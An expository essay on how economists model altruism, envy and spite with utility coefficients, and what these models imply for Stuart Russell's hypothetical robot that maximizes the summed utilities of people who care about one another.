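# Altruism coefficients and the question of whom an AI should serve

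## How economists put concern for others into a utility function

An altruism coefficient is a number that measures how much one person cares about another. Economists use it to model people who give something up for a child, a friend or a stranger. A negative coefficient describes people who will accept a loss to see someone else do badly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the coefficient the "caring factor", and in *Human Compatible* (2019) he uses it to ask what an AI system should do when it can help several people who may love, ignore or resent one another. Economists began working with the coefficient much earlier, and they were the first to find most of the difficulties with it.

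Utility, in economics, is a number that ranks outcomes by how much a person prefers them. If Alice prefers a new job to her old one, the new job has the higher utility for her, and her reasons do not matter: it may pay better, or it may let her live near her brother, who is lonely. To get at concern for others it helps to split her utility in two. One part is her intrinsic well-being, written w_A, which is how well her own life goes, leaving out any concern for others. The rest comes from how things go for the people she cares about. With one such person, Bob, the simplest version is

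U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B

where C_AB is Alice's altruism coefficient toward Bob. Bob has a coefficient toward Alice, C_BA, and nothing guarantees that the two match.

The coefficient C_AB measures how much of her own well-being Alice would give up to bring Bob one unit. At 0 she would give up nothing, at 0.5 as much as half a unit, and at 1 as much as a full unit, so that his well-being counts as much as hers. If the coefficient is negative, she counts his gains as losses, and at −0.5 she would give up as much as half a unit to make him one unit worse off. A later section discusses whether such spite deserves any weight. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2021) still uses this form, with money in place of well-being and negative values ruled out, to study the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose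 each player gets 3 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A player who expects the other to cooperate gives up 2 by cooperating and saves the other player 3, so she cooperates if her coefficient is at least two thirds.

Well-being is not proportional to money, and this affects how much an altruist gives. Suppose that well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption, so that every 10 percent rise in consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Alice, with a coefficient of 0.5, divides a fixed sum between herself and Bob. She keeps two thirds, because ln x_A + 0.5 ln x_B is largest when Bob has half as much as she has. If Bob already has more than half of what she has, she gives him nothing, and an observer might mistake her for an egoist.

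The formula also needs a common scale for the two people's well-being. If we measure Bob's in units half the size, Alice's coefficient halves, though her feelings have not changed. Some economists doubt that anyone can compare well-being across people. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) reply in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* that their models make the comparison only inside one person's preferences. Alice has to know which trade-offs between herself and Bob she would accept, but nobody has to find the true exchange rate between their well-being. This is enough to describe Alice's preferences, but not to add her utility to Bob's.

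### Edgeworth's sympathetic bargainers

Francis Edgeworth gave an early version of the weight in a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He was studying bargains that competition does not settle, such as one between an employer and a union. Such bargains have a range of deals from which neither side can gain more except at the other's expense. Edgeworth called this range the contract curve, and selfish bargainers might end up anywhere on it. He then supposed that the two sides felt some sympathy for each other, as he thought people did "even now in domestic, and one day perhaps in political, contracts". Each would maximise his own utility (intrinsic well-being, in the terms used here) plus the other's utility multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy".

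Edgeworth observed that the contract curve narrows to the utilitarian point, the deal with the greatest total utility, as the coefficients rise. For example, Alice and Bob might divide 100 between them, each with well-being logarithmic in their own share. If both are selfish, every division is on the curve, since any change hurts one of them. If both have a coefficient of 0.5, Alice's favourite division gives her 67 and Bob's gives her 33. Both would rather Alice get 67 than any larger share, and 33 than any smaller one, so only divisions that give her between 33 and 67 are on the curve. At 0.8 the range is 44 to 56. At 1 both want an equal split, so they have nothing to bargain about.

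### Becker's family and the rotten kid

For decades, economists made little use of utility functions that include concern for others. Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, remarked that a few had included other people's attributes around the turn of the twentieth century but had then done nothing with them. His own model starts with a family whose "head" cares enough about the other members to give them money. The others may be entirely selfish.

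Suppose a parent earns 100 and has two children, Ann and Ben, who earn 10 each. Well-being is again logarithmic, and the parent has a coefficient of 0.5 toward each child. The family has 120 in all. The parent prefers to keep 60 and have each child end up with 30, so each child receives a gift of 20.

If 5 of Ben's earnings are moved to Ann, the parent still wants 60, 30 and 30, and reaches that split by giving Ann 15 and Ben 25. Nobody's consumption changes. Becker concluded that redistribution within a family linked by gifts has no effect, and that each member has some insurance against disaster, because the head of the family makes up part of any loss. He also concluded that if gifts and bequests link the generations, public debt does not enrich the living at the expense of their descendants, because parents leave larger bequests to cover the future taxes.

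If Ann is selfish but looks ahead, she does whatever makes the family as a whole richer. Suppose she can give up 4 to bring Ben 12. Family income rises to 128, and the parent now wants to keep 64 and leave each child with 32. Ann earns only 6, but the parent's gift to her rises to 26, so she ends with 32 instead of 30. If she instead took 4 for herself at a cost of 12 to Ben, family income would fall to 112 and she would end with 28. This result is called the rotten kid theorem, a name Becker credits to the Barro family. Becker writes that "the amount of 'love' required in a family is economized", because one member's concern is enough to make the others act as if they cared too.

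The result depends on the parent giving something to every member, both before and after someone acts. If Ben earns 60 instead of 10, he is already better off than the parent would choose to make him, so he receives nothing, and only the parent's and Ann's incomes go into the common pot. Ann ends with about 36.7. If she gives up 4 so that Ben can gain 12, she ends with about 35.3. She is worse off because the parent has no gift to Ben to cut back.

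Theodore Bergstrom, in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), showed by examples that the theorem is false unless utility is transferable, meaning roughly that moving money from one child to another moves utility between them at a fixed rate. The theorem can fail when children care about what they do as well as what they consume, because a child can then change how much she benefits from the parent's money.

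In one such case, the parent has 60 to share between Ann and Ben and wants to maximize the sum of the square roots of their utilities, which counts both children but favors the worse-off one. Each unit of money is worth one unit of utility to either child, so each gets 30. Then Ann stops working. The money to share falls to 30, but with her new free time each unit is worth twice as much to her, so the parent gives her 20 and Ben 10. Ann's utility rises from 30 to 40, and Ben's falls to 10. This is wasteful, because both children would have been better off if Ann had kept working and the parent had split the 60 into 45 and 15. But Ann knows that a parent who divides the money afterwards would have split it evenly.

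Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, gives the exact condition, "conditional transferable utility". Each child's utility must take the form

u_i = A x_i + B_i

where x_i is the money spent on child i. A and B_i may both depend on what everybody in the family does, but A has to be the same for every child. Ann broke the rule by raising A for herself alone. When A is common to all, whatever the children do only makes the total of utility available for sharing larger or smaller, and so long as the head lets every child share in an increase, each child wants the total to be as large as possible. The condition is demanding. Bergstrom lists failures when a child can take too much leisure, when family members choose between spending now and spending later, and when the family faces an all-or-nothing choice such as whether to move. These are "slight concessions toward realism", in his phrase.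 One generous person can line up the interests of several selfish ones, then, but only if they cannot tilt the generosity toward themselves.

### Kindness from other motives

Economists can't infer an altruism coefficient from a gift alone, because the giver may enjoy the act of giving, whatever it does for the recipient. They call this motive warm glow, after James Andreoni's 1990 theory of giving, and Evren and Minardi (2011) define it as behaviour that serves others and is valuable to the actor in itself. Alice's utility function then directly includes the amount she gives, alongside or instead of Bob's well-being.

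The two motives lead to different behavior. Suppose Alice gives Bob $500 a year, and the government then taxes her $100 and gives it to him. If she cares only about how the two of them fare, she cuts her gift to $400 and both end up where they were, as in Becker's family. If she gives only for the warm glow, she likes giving as much as before but is a little poorer, so she cuts her gift slightly and Bob ends up with more. Becker proposed a similar test. His model implies that people give less when recipients' incomes rise, while a model that treats the gift as just another good the giver buys does not. He cited a study of American giving between 1929 and 1966 that found the effect. This counts against warm glow as the only motive but does not exclude a mixture, since a giver moved by both would also cut back, just by less. Evren and Minardi distinguish warm glow in another way, by arguing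 that a person who feels it values having a selfish option even when she plans to turn it down.

People also help others because they expect something in return, which Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls instrumental reciprocity. A shopkeeper who readily replaces a faulty kettle may have a coefficient of zero toward the customer and simply want repeat business. Sobel distinguishes this from intrinsic reciprocity, in which a person does value what happens to someone else, but the value depends on how that other person behaves. His example is Paul, an executive who sabotages his company's files after his boss, Marsha, fires him. A fixed negative coefficient toward Marsha explains why Paul wants to hurt her, but not why he waited until he had lost his job. A coefficient that falls when Marsha treats him badly would explain the timing too. Instrumental and intrinsic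 reciprocity also lead to different predictions. If Paul is building a reputation that will benefit him later, he should be less inclined to sabotage the older he is. If he is responding to an insult, it should matter whether Marsha had any choice. Sobel warns that a determined theorist can make nearly any single act fit a favourite explanation, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring coefficients from behaviour.

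### Caring about Bob's utility, and the circle that follows

So far Alice's concern has stopped at Bob's well-being. But Bob has concerns of his own, and if Alice wants for him what he wants for himself, she should care about his utility, with everything he cares about included. Utility that depends on other people's well-being or utility is interdependent utility, and Simon and colleagues regard the version built on utility as the truer picture of altruism that respects the other person's preferences. It creates an obvious puzzle. If Alice's utility depends on Bob's and Bob's on hers, neither number seems to exist until the other does. Write a for Alice's weight on Bob's utility and b for his weight on hers:

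U_A = w_A + a U_B

U_B = w_B + b U_A

Putting the second line into the first gives U_A = w_A + a w_B + ab U_A. Collecting the terms in U_A,

U_A = (w_A + a w_B) / (1 − ab)

and in the same way U_B = (w_B + b w_A) / (1 − ab). Let a and b both be 0.5, with w_A = 10 and w_B = 4. Then U_A = 12 / 0.75 = 16 and U_B = 9 / 0.75 = 12. The numbers check: 10 plus half of 12 is 16, and 4 plus half of 16 is 12.

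Alice's utility can also be calculated step by step. Counting only well-being, it is 10 + 2 = 12. Each loop from Alice to Bob and back then adds a quarter of the previous amount (3, then 0.75, then a little under 0.19), and the sum approaches 16. Some decision theorists object that this counts the same enjoyment repeatedly. Simon and colleagues answer that solving both equations at once avoids the endless process and gives a consistent pair of values.

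With only two people, the loop changes the size of Alice's utility but not her choices. Dividing by 1 − ab scales all her utilities by the same factor, here four thirds, so their order stays the same. She chooses exactly as she would if she cared about Bob's well-being with C_AB = 0.5. The size of her utility matters once someone adds it to another person's.

The solution makes sense only while ab is below 1. With the same 10 and 4, Alice's utility is already about 72 at a = b = 0.9. At a = b = 1 the equations become U_A = 10 + U_B and U_B = 4 + U_A, which together give U_A = U_A + 14, so there is no solution. When ab is above 1, a solution exists again, but it is absurd. With a = b = 2 the formula gives U_A = −6 and U_B = −8, and both utilities fall if Alice's own life improves. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) discusses both problems and a third that appears when the equations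 are not linear. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, then both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1, so the couple may be happy together or miserable together, and the equations don't determine which.

For two people who care about each other, the product of their weights must be less than 1. Alice can put a weight of 3 on Bob's utility if he puts a weight of 0.2 on hers. For larger groups, Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses dominant-diagonal matrices to study when such a system gives each person a single utility function over who gets what. Roughly, after a suitable choice of units, the weights each person puts on everyone else must add up to less than 1, so that the feedback between their utilities dies out. Hori (2001), in *Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence*, gives conditions under which utility functions of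 this kind exist more generally.

A third person brings in something new. Let Alice put a weight of 0.5 on Bob's utility, and Bob a weight of 0.5 on that of Carol, whom Alice has never met. Carol cares only about herself. Bob's utility is w_B + 0.5 w_C, so Alice's is

U_A = w_A + 0.5 w_B + 0.25 w_C

and Alice has acquired a coefficient of 0.25 toward a stranger. Had she cared only about Bob's well-being, Carol would not appear at all. If Carol returns Bob's affection, also at 0.5, the loop between them raises Alice's coefficients to two thirds for Bob and one third for Carol. Here caring about utility does change choices, because Alice will now give up more of her own well-being for Bob than before. Between Bob and Carol she weighs well-being two to one, exactly as Bob does. She has taken over his priorities, and would have done so equally if they were unfair. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis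 (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, use a similar trio to make a reasonable complaint about the algebra: it represents Alice as working out effects on a person she may not know exists.

Ray and Vohra proved that such interdependent feelings do not lead people into outcomes that are bad for everyone, provided two conditions hold. First, each person's action affects the others only by changing that person's own well-being. Second, the equations have exactly one solution for every combination of actions, and the solutions neither grow without limit nor jump suddenly. Then in every equilibrium, meaning a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone, no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This holds for love, hatred and any mixture of the two.

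The restriction on how actions affect others is severe. It excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector takes something from the other player directly, and the division of a fixed stock of goods, where one person's share limits the other's. Heifetz and colleagues work through a case of the second kind, with two people who have logarithmic well-being and no way to trade. If Alice holds 80 of 100 units and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's utility, both would prefer that some of her share went to Bob, so a planner who moved it would leave both better off.

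## What a machine does when it adds up the utilities of people who care about one another

A planner who can make both Alice and Bob better off does not have to weigh one against the other. Once those gains run out, every further change helps one of them at the other's expense, and the planner needs a rule. In Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) the planner is a robot called Robbie, which serves both people and maximizes the sum of their utilities. Endnote 27 to chapter 9 uses the simple form, in which concern stops at the other person's well-being: U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B for Alice and U_B = w_B + C_BA w_A for Bob. Adding the two and collecting terms gives

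U_A + U_B = (1 + C_BA) w_A + (1 + C_AB) w_B

Alice's well-being has a weight of 1 + C_BA, where the 1 comes from her own desire for it and C_BA comes from Bob's. Her kindness raises Bob's weight but not her own. If they care about each other equally, their weights are equal, and Robbie divides things as it would between two egoists. In a larger group, a person's weight is 1 plus the sum of everyone else's coefficients toward that person. A grandmother with ten relatives who each have a coefficient of 0.2 toward her has a weight of 3, while a man nobody knows has a weight of 1.

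Suppose Robbie has 10 units to divide and well-being is the natural logarithm of a person's share. Alice is selfish, so C_AB is 0, and Bob's coefficient toward her is 0.5. Adding their utilities gives Alice's well-being a weight of 1.5 and Bob's a weight of 1. Because well-being is logarithmic, the best shares are proportional to the weights, so Alice gets 6 and Bob gets 4. Alice's utility is ln 6, or about 1.79. Bob's is ln 4 + 0.5 ln 6, or about 2.28. This matches Russell's point on page 229 that the nicer person typically ends up with less well-being but may be happier overall.

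Russell is right to write "may", because Bob's affection adds to his utility only if Alice's well-being is above zero, and the model doesn't fix where zero lies. If the same goods were counted as one crate instead of ten units, Robbie would still give Alice 60 percent, but the logarithms would be negative, so Bob's utility would be about −1.17 and Alice's about −0.51.

### Why add utilities at all

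Robbie's rule assumes that people's preferences are what counts, that it makes sense to compare one person's utility with another's, and that everyone's utility deserves the same weight. The main support for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person ranks uncertain options by expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that whoever chooses on their behalf does the same, and is indifferent between two options whenever all of those people are. Harsanyi proved that the chooser must then rank options by a weighted sum of the people's utilities.

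A coin toss between two plans shows why. The first plan gives Alice a utility of 4 and Bob 0, and the second gives Alice 0 and Bob 4, so the toss is worth 2 to each. If a third plan gives each of them 2 for certain, both are indifferent between it and the toss, so Robbie must be indifferent too. A robot that judged plans only by the worse-off person's utility would not be indifferent, because it would value the third plan at 2 and the toss at 0. Anyone who thinks equality matters in itself will object to requiring this indifference, since the toss always leaves one person with nothing.

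The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, gets equal weights by adding an axiom that the chooser treats everyone alike. He also argues separately that a person who had to pick a society, with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position, would pick the one with the highest average utility. Because he assumes that people's preferences already favor their families and friends over strangers, his sum gives extra weight to people whom others love, as Robbie's does.

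Russell points out that the theorem also assumes everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen. In his example, Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Both are happy with a plan to see a movie if it rains and go to the beach if it doesn't, because each expects to get their way. Andrew Critch, Nishant Desai and Russell showed in 2018 that a machine making the best such plans must shift weight toward the people whose predictions come true. If Alice and Bob began with equal weights, and she had put the chance of rain at 80 percent while he had put it at 30 percent, the ratio of her weight to his after a rainy day would be 8 to 3.

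### Comparing Alice's utility with Bob's

The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but that if it were more sensitive to everything in the same ratio, nobody could find out. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. In Russell's example, Alice might value a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1, or at 1,000 and −1,000. Either way, she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so nobody can tell from her choices which values are hers.

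Robbie's decisions depend heavily on how Alice's and Bob's utility scales compare. If both were selfish and had the same scale, each would get 5 of the 10 units. If Alice's scale were twice as large as Bob's, she would get 6.67, and if it were a thousand times as large, Bob would get about a hundredth of a unit. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a person with such intense experiences a utility monster. Russell thinks it is inadequate to reply that no such people exist, because humans are already roughly utility monsters compared with rats.

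Russell replies to Jevons and Arrow that choices are not the only evidence. If Alice and Bob smile and smack their lips in the same way over a lollipop, and their brains respond in nearly the same way, it would be odd to insist that one enjoys it a thousand times as much. Robbie could also ask how lollipops and pinpricks each compare with five more minutes in an airport departure lounge, since everyone has similar amounts of time. Russell suspects that people's scales differ, though seldom by very large factors, and that machines can start with a broad guess and improve it by observation. Harsanyi similarly argues that we believe other people have feelings only because we assume that similar people react in similar ways. Someone who accepts that assumption has no good reason to reject it when judging how much another person enjoys a meal.

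These arguments make a thousandfold difference hard to believe, but they are weaker evidence against a twofold one, which would still move 1.67 of the 10 units. Waiting time does not settle the question either, because people may differ in how much they mind waiting.

### Would Bob refuse a larger share?

Russell expects some readers to find it unfair that Bob gets less merely because he is nicer. He replies that Bob would be at peace with the result, and would even "resist any attempt to transfer resources from Alice to himself". In the 10-unit example this is wrong. If Robbie moved one unit from Alice to Bob, so that each had 5, Bob's utility would rise from 2.28 to 2.41. Bob would lose some utility because Alice had less, but he would gain more from his own larger share.

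The claim fails for a general reason. At Robbie's best division, moving a tiny amount from one person to the other leaves the sum unchanged, so whatever utility one gains, the other loses. Bob could lose by receiving only if Alice gained by giving, which a selfish Alice never does. For other coefficients, let m be the well-being Alice would get from a little more, per unit. At the best division the same amount would bring Bob m(1 + C_BA)/(1 + C_AB). Taking it from Alice costs him C_BA m in sympathy, so his net gain per unit is

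m (1 − C_AB C_BA) / (1 + C_AB)

As long as neither person is spiteful, this is positive whenever C_AB times C_BA is below 1.

Russell's claim would hold if Bob chose the division himself. With a coefficient of 0.5, he would keep 6.67, give Alice 3.33 and refuse to take any more from her. But then he would have more than she does, which is not the case Russell is defending. Bob would choose the smaller share only if his coefficient were above 1. Russell may have this in mind when he suggests imagining Alice as Bob's newborn daughter. A father with a coefficient of 2 would keep 3.33, give the baby 6.67 and refuse to take anything back. Robbie would give her 7.5, because it adds the baby's own utility to her father's concern for her. Even this father would then want a little back.

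Waste could also make Bob refuse a transfer from Alice. At the 6 and 4 split, he would refuse if less than a third of what she gave up reached him. But Russell mentions no such losses, and without them Bob's wishes cannot justify giving him only 4.

### Counting Alice's well-being twice

A natural explanation is that Robbie counts Alice's well-being twice, once through her own utility and again through Bob's. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to utilitarianism in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what people get themselves, from external preferences, which concern what others get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater, and many people who never swim favor the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, swimmers benefit from other people's wishes as well as their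 own, and theatergoers may lose because fewer people admire them.

Economists have had a parallel dispute about cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a project costs with what people would pay for it. Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, argued that analysts should add up only what the project is worth to each person privately. Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, reaches the same conclusion for cases where people's concern for others respects what those others want for themselves. Whether analysts also count people's concern for others can make a large difference. In a survey Bergstrom describes, people in Greensboro, North Carolina, would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

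Bergstrom explains the problem with another Alice and Bob, who are thinking of renting a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. It has a study that Alice values at $100 and a lounge that Bob values at $100. Alice would also pay $50 for Bob to have the lounge, and Bob would pay $50 for Alice to have the study. An analyst adds these amounts to get $300 in benefits and recommends the move. But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, so each is $25 worse off and also sorry about the other's loss. The analyst included the value each places on the other having a room but left out how much each minds the other paying for it.

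Robbie would avoid this mistake and turn the apartment down, because rent lowers well-being and the sum counts sympathy for losses as well as for gains. The disagreement with Bergstrom arises when only one of the two people cares about the other. Suppose utility is proportional to money, Bob has a coefficient of 0.5 toward a selfish Alice, and a project would bring her $100 at a cost to him of $120. The project's private value is less than its cost, and no way of sharing the cost would leave both better off. Yet Robbie goes ahead, because Bob's sympathy adds $50 to Alice's $100 and the total exceeds the cost. Bob is still worse off by the equivalent of $70 after counting that $50.

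This does not prove Robbie wrong, because Bergstrom is looking for projects from which everyone could gain, while Robbie will accept a loss to one person for a larger gain in the total. Bergstrom also shows that adding private values can lead us to reject projects that everyone would welcome, because an altruist may gladly take a private loss for someone else's sake. The economist Michael Hanemann disagreed with Milgrom, arguing that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other.

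### Equal well-being or equal say

If Robbie added up well-being alone, Alice and Bob would each get 5. This would remove the double counting and the penalty for kindness, but it would also ignore something Bob wants. Under Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, which Russell adopts, a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person. If Bob's preferences include Alice's happiness, a robot that leaves it out is deciding for him what he should care about.

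This argument is strongest when Bob cares a great deal. With a coefficient of 2, he would rather Alice had 6.67 than 5, and so would she. An even split would then leave both of them worse off by their own lights. With a coefficient of 0.5 the even split has no such flaw, since any change from it would hurt one of them. It even satisfies Harsanyi's theorem, because

w_A + w_B = 0.5 U_A + U_B

A robot that counts only well-being in effect gives Alice's utility half the weight of Bob's. Harsanyi's theorem allows this, so the choice between 5–5 and 6–4 depends on whether equal treatment means giving equal weight to people's well-being or to everything they want.

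Russell replies to the charge of unfairness that if Bob resented the outcome, the model would need a term for resentment. Such a term would indeed change the answer. If Bob lost a quarter of a unit of utility for every unit by which Alice's well-being exceeded his, Robbie would divide the 10 units evenly. But then Bob gets an equal share only if he minds not having one, whereas people who call the 6 and 4 split unfair usually mean that it wrongs him even if he doesn't complain.

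If the goods can be transferred, Robbie could divide them evenly and let Bob give some away. Bob would keep his 5 if his coefficient were 0.5, but would give Alice 1.67 if it were 2, and both would have what they wanted. This respects Bob's concern for Alice without penalizing him for it, though it doesn't work for things he can't give away, such as a medical treatment.

### Whether preferences are the right target

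*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the premise that a machine should satisfy people's combined preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a utility function leaves out much of what matters to them. A total of preferences may therefore fail to track how well people's lives go or what they could justify to one another. The paper also argues that maximizing such a total is computationally intractable and gives people an incentive to misrepresent what they want. Russell's model gives Bob this incentive. If he hid his affection and Robbie took him for an egoist, Robbie would give him 5 instead of 4, raising his true utility from 2.28 to 2.41.

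Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A household assistant might reasonably take account of how much Bob loves his daughter. A system that rations hospital beds might go by medical need, regardless of how many relatives a patient has. People who disagree about the standards would still need a fair way to settle them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that they do so by reaching an agreement instead of adding up their utilities.

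## Whether spite, envy and pride should count

So far Alice and Bob have been kind or indifferent to each other. Russell calls a coefficient below zero negative altruism, which is different from greed. A selfish Alice takes Bob's slice of pie only because she wants to eat it. An Alice with negative altruism is happier when Bob loses his slice, even if it goes in the bin.

Economists look for this motive with money-burning games, in which players can pay to destroy one another's earnings. Edge's short essay *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes such behavior from punishing people who break social norms, which can serve a purpose. Some players even punish a partner who has just cooperated with them. Baumann and Baumann (2025) argue in *When Reciprocity Is Not Enough* that reciprocity cannot always explain such punishment, while a model that allows for both altruism and sadism can.

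When Robbie adds up utilities, Bob's well-being has a weight of 1 + C_AB, so Alice's spite cancels part of Bob's own wish to do well. If C_AB is −0.5, Bob's weight is half what it would be if Alice were indifferent to him. If Bob is selfish and Robbie has the same 10 units to divide as before, Alice then gets 6.67 and Bob 3.33, whereas two selfish people would get 5 each. If C_AB is −1, Bob's weight is zero and Alice gets everything. If C_AB is −1.5, Bob's weight is −0.5, so Robbie would harm Bob to please Alice if this didn't reduce her own well-being. Destroying one unit of Bob's well-being would lower his utility by 1 and raise hers by 1.5.

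Few people hate anyone that much, but dislike adds up across a group. If 30 villagers each have a coefficient of −0.05 toward a man nobody likes, his weight is also −0.5, although none of them would give up more than a twentieth of a unit to make him lose a whole unit.

### Harsanyi's case for ignoring ill will

In a 1977 paper reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi argued for leaving preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum that a moral chooser maximizes. He claims that all our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else out of sheer malice. If the sum should include only what goodwill gives us reason to promote, then these preferences don't belong in it.

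Harsanyi would first replace people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He accepts that some people might be spiteful even then, but he still excludes their spite. He says such a person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

The argument depends mainly on the claim about malice. Goodwill toward Alice can justify acts that leave Bob worse off, such as giving her the last hospital bed, so harm to Bob is not enough to cancel her claim. Her claim is cancelled only when she wants the harm itself. Harsanyi cites another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, for the opposite view. A utilitarian who holds that view could answer that Bob's own utility already counts against hurting him, and that satisfying any wish has some value. But as the village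 example shows, this would let enough mild dislike outweigh anyone's interests.

Harsanyi also acknowledged that philosophers still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. The sign of a coefficient is not enough to identify them. Sen and Williams describe a Mr. A who does not want to read a certain book, but wants even more for Ms. B not to read it. If he cares about her and thinks the book would corrupt her, nothing on Harsanyi's list excludes his wish. Sen and Williams suggest that it might still deserve less weight, because what she reads is her decision. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists preferences about other people's conduct among the problems with building machines to satisfy whatever preferences people reveal.

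### Whether designers may leave spite out

On page 229 Russell tentatively accepts Harsanyi's exclusion, saying that designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" here. Yet nine pages earlier he writes that AI researchers have no business deciding what people's preferences should be. The best reply is that the exclusion does not change Alice's preferences. She can still hate Bob, and Robbie can still use that to predict what she will do. The designers decide only which of her wishes give Robbie a reason to act against someone else. They cannot avoid making such a decision, because giving everyone's utility equal weight is also a decision about which wishes count.

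This reply weakens one argument for counting Bob's affection for Alice, which was that a robot that ignored it would be deciding for him what he should care about. If that is a good objection to deleting kindness, it also applies to deleting spite. Designers who delete only spite are relying on Harsanyi's premise about goodwill and so making a moral judgment of their own, though one most people would share.

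Where hatred is strong and mutual, the exclusion can even go against what everyone wants. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a coefficient of −2 toward the other, and a plan would cost each of them one unit of well-being. Each loses 1 and gains 2 from the other's loss, so both favor the plan. A Robbie that counts spite carries it out, and a Robbie that ignores spite refuses them both. Milder spite does not lead to this conflict. If Alice's coefficient is −0.5 and Bob is selfish, then

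w_A + w_B = U_A + 1.5 U_B

and ignoring her spite amounts to giving Bob's utility one and a half times the weight of hers.

### Envy, pride and positional goods

Russell thinks negative altruism comes more from envy and pride than from sadism. He retells a story he heard from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children.

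In endnote 31 to chapter 9, Russell gives Alice a coefficient of envy, E, for how much she minds Bob being better off than she is, and a coefficient of pride, P, for how much she enjoys being better off than he is. Writing C for C_AB, her utility is

U_A = w_A + C w_B − E (w_B − w_A) + P (w_A − w_B)

and collecting terms gives

U_A = (1 + E + P) w_A + (C − E − P) w_B

Envy and pride lower the weight on Bob's well-being, as spite does, but they also raise the weight on Alice's own, so they give her a greater advantage in Robbie's sum than spite alone would. If C is 0, E + P is 0.5 and Bob is selfish, the weights are 1.5 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, and she gets 7.5 of the 10 units. If Bob is equally envious and proud, the weights return to 1 each, because whatever one of them gains from the comparison the other loses. An exclusion rule makes no difference in that case, but it matters when people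 differ, because without it the most envious person gets the most.

Competition for status can also waste resources. Russell borrows the economist Fred Hirsch's idea of a positional good, which people value partly because it is scarce or better than what others have. His examples include an Olympic medal, a house and an accent. Suppose Alice and Bob can each give up one unit of well-being, by working longer hours, to buy a grander car. If only one of them has such a car, the owner gains 3 in utility from being ahead and the other loses 3 from being behind. Each is 2 better off buying, whatever the other does. So both buy, neither gets ahead, and each loses 1. Robbie would prefer that neither bought.

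Alice and Bob compare cars in this example, not well-being as in the formula. Russell thinks envy and pride usually work this way. Alice sees Bob's car but may not see the hours he worked for it, so she can envy a man whose life is going worse than hers.

### Telling envy from weak affection

To ignore Alice's envy and pride, Robbie has to know how strong they are. Suppose she cares a good deal about Bob, with C = 0.6, but E + P is 0.4. Her utility is

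1.4 w_A + 0.2 w_B

Dividing this by 1.4 changes none of her choices and gives w_A + (1/7) w_B, the utility of an Alice who cares only slightly about Bob and never compares herself with him. Robbie therefore cannot tell the two Alices apart by watching their choices. But once Robbie deletes envy and pride, it should treat them differently. With a selfish Bob, the Alice who cares a good deal should get 3.85 of the 10 units, because her full affection now adds to Bob's weight, while the Alice who cares only slightly should get 4.67.

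Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, offer a way to get more out of choices, by letting a person's concern depend on who is ahead. For two people their formula is

U_A = x_A − α max(x_B − x_A, 0) − β max(x_A − x_B, 0)

where x is money, α is how much Alice minds being behind and β is how much she minds being ahead. If both are positive she is averse to inequality, and will pay to narrow the gap in either direction. When she is ahead and β is 0.5, she is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to Bob. When she is behind and α is 4, she will give up a dollar to cost him $1.25. The same person can therefore be generous in one situation and destructive in another.

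Suppose, then, that Alice feels envy only when she is behind and pride only when she is ahead. If C is 0.6, E is 0.4 and she has no pride, she behaves as if her coefficient were 0.6 when ahead and 1/7 when behind. An Alice with a coefficient of 1/7 and no envy or pride behaves the same way in both positions, so Robbie can now distinguish them. But if the first Alice also has a pride of 0.4, she too behaves as if her coefficient were 1/7 in both positions, and Robbie can no longer tell them apart. By comparing Alice's choices when ahead and behind, Robbie can detect a difference between her envy and her pride, but not how strong each one is.

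Fehr and Schmidt leave people who enjoy being ahead out of their model. They believe such people exist but argue that they have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments the model is meant to explain. Robbie cannot leave pride out for the same reason, because pride changes the sum whether or not it affects the outcome of a game.

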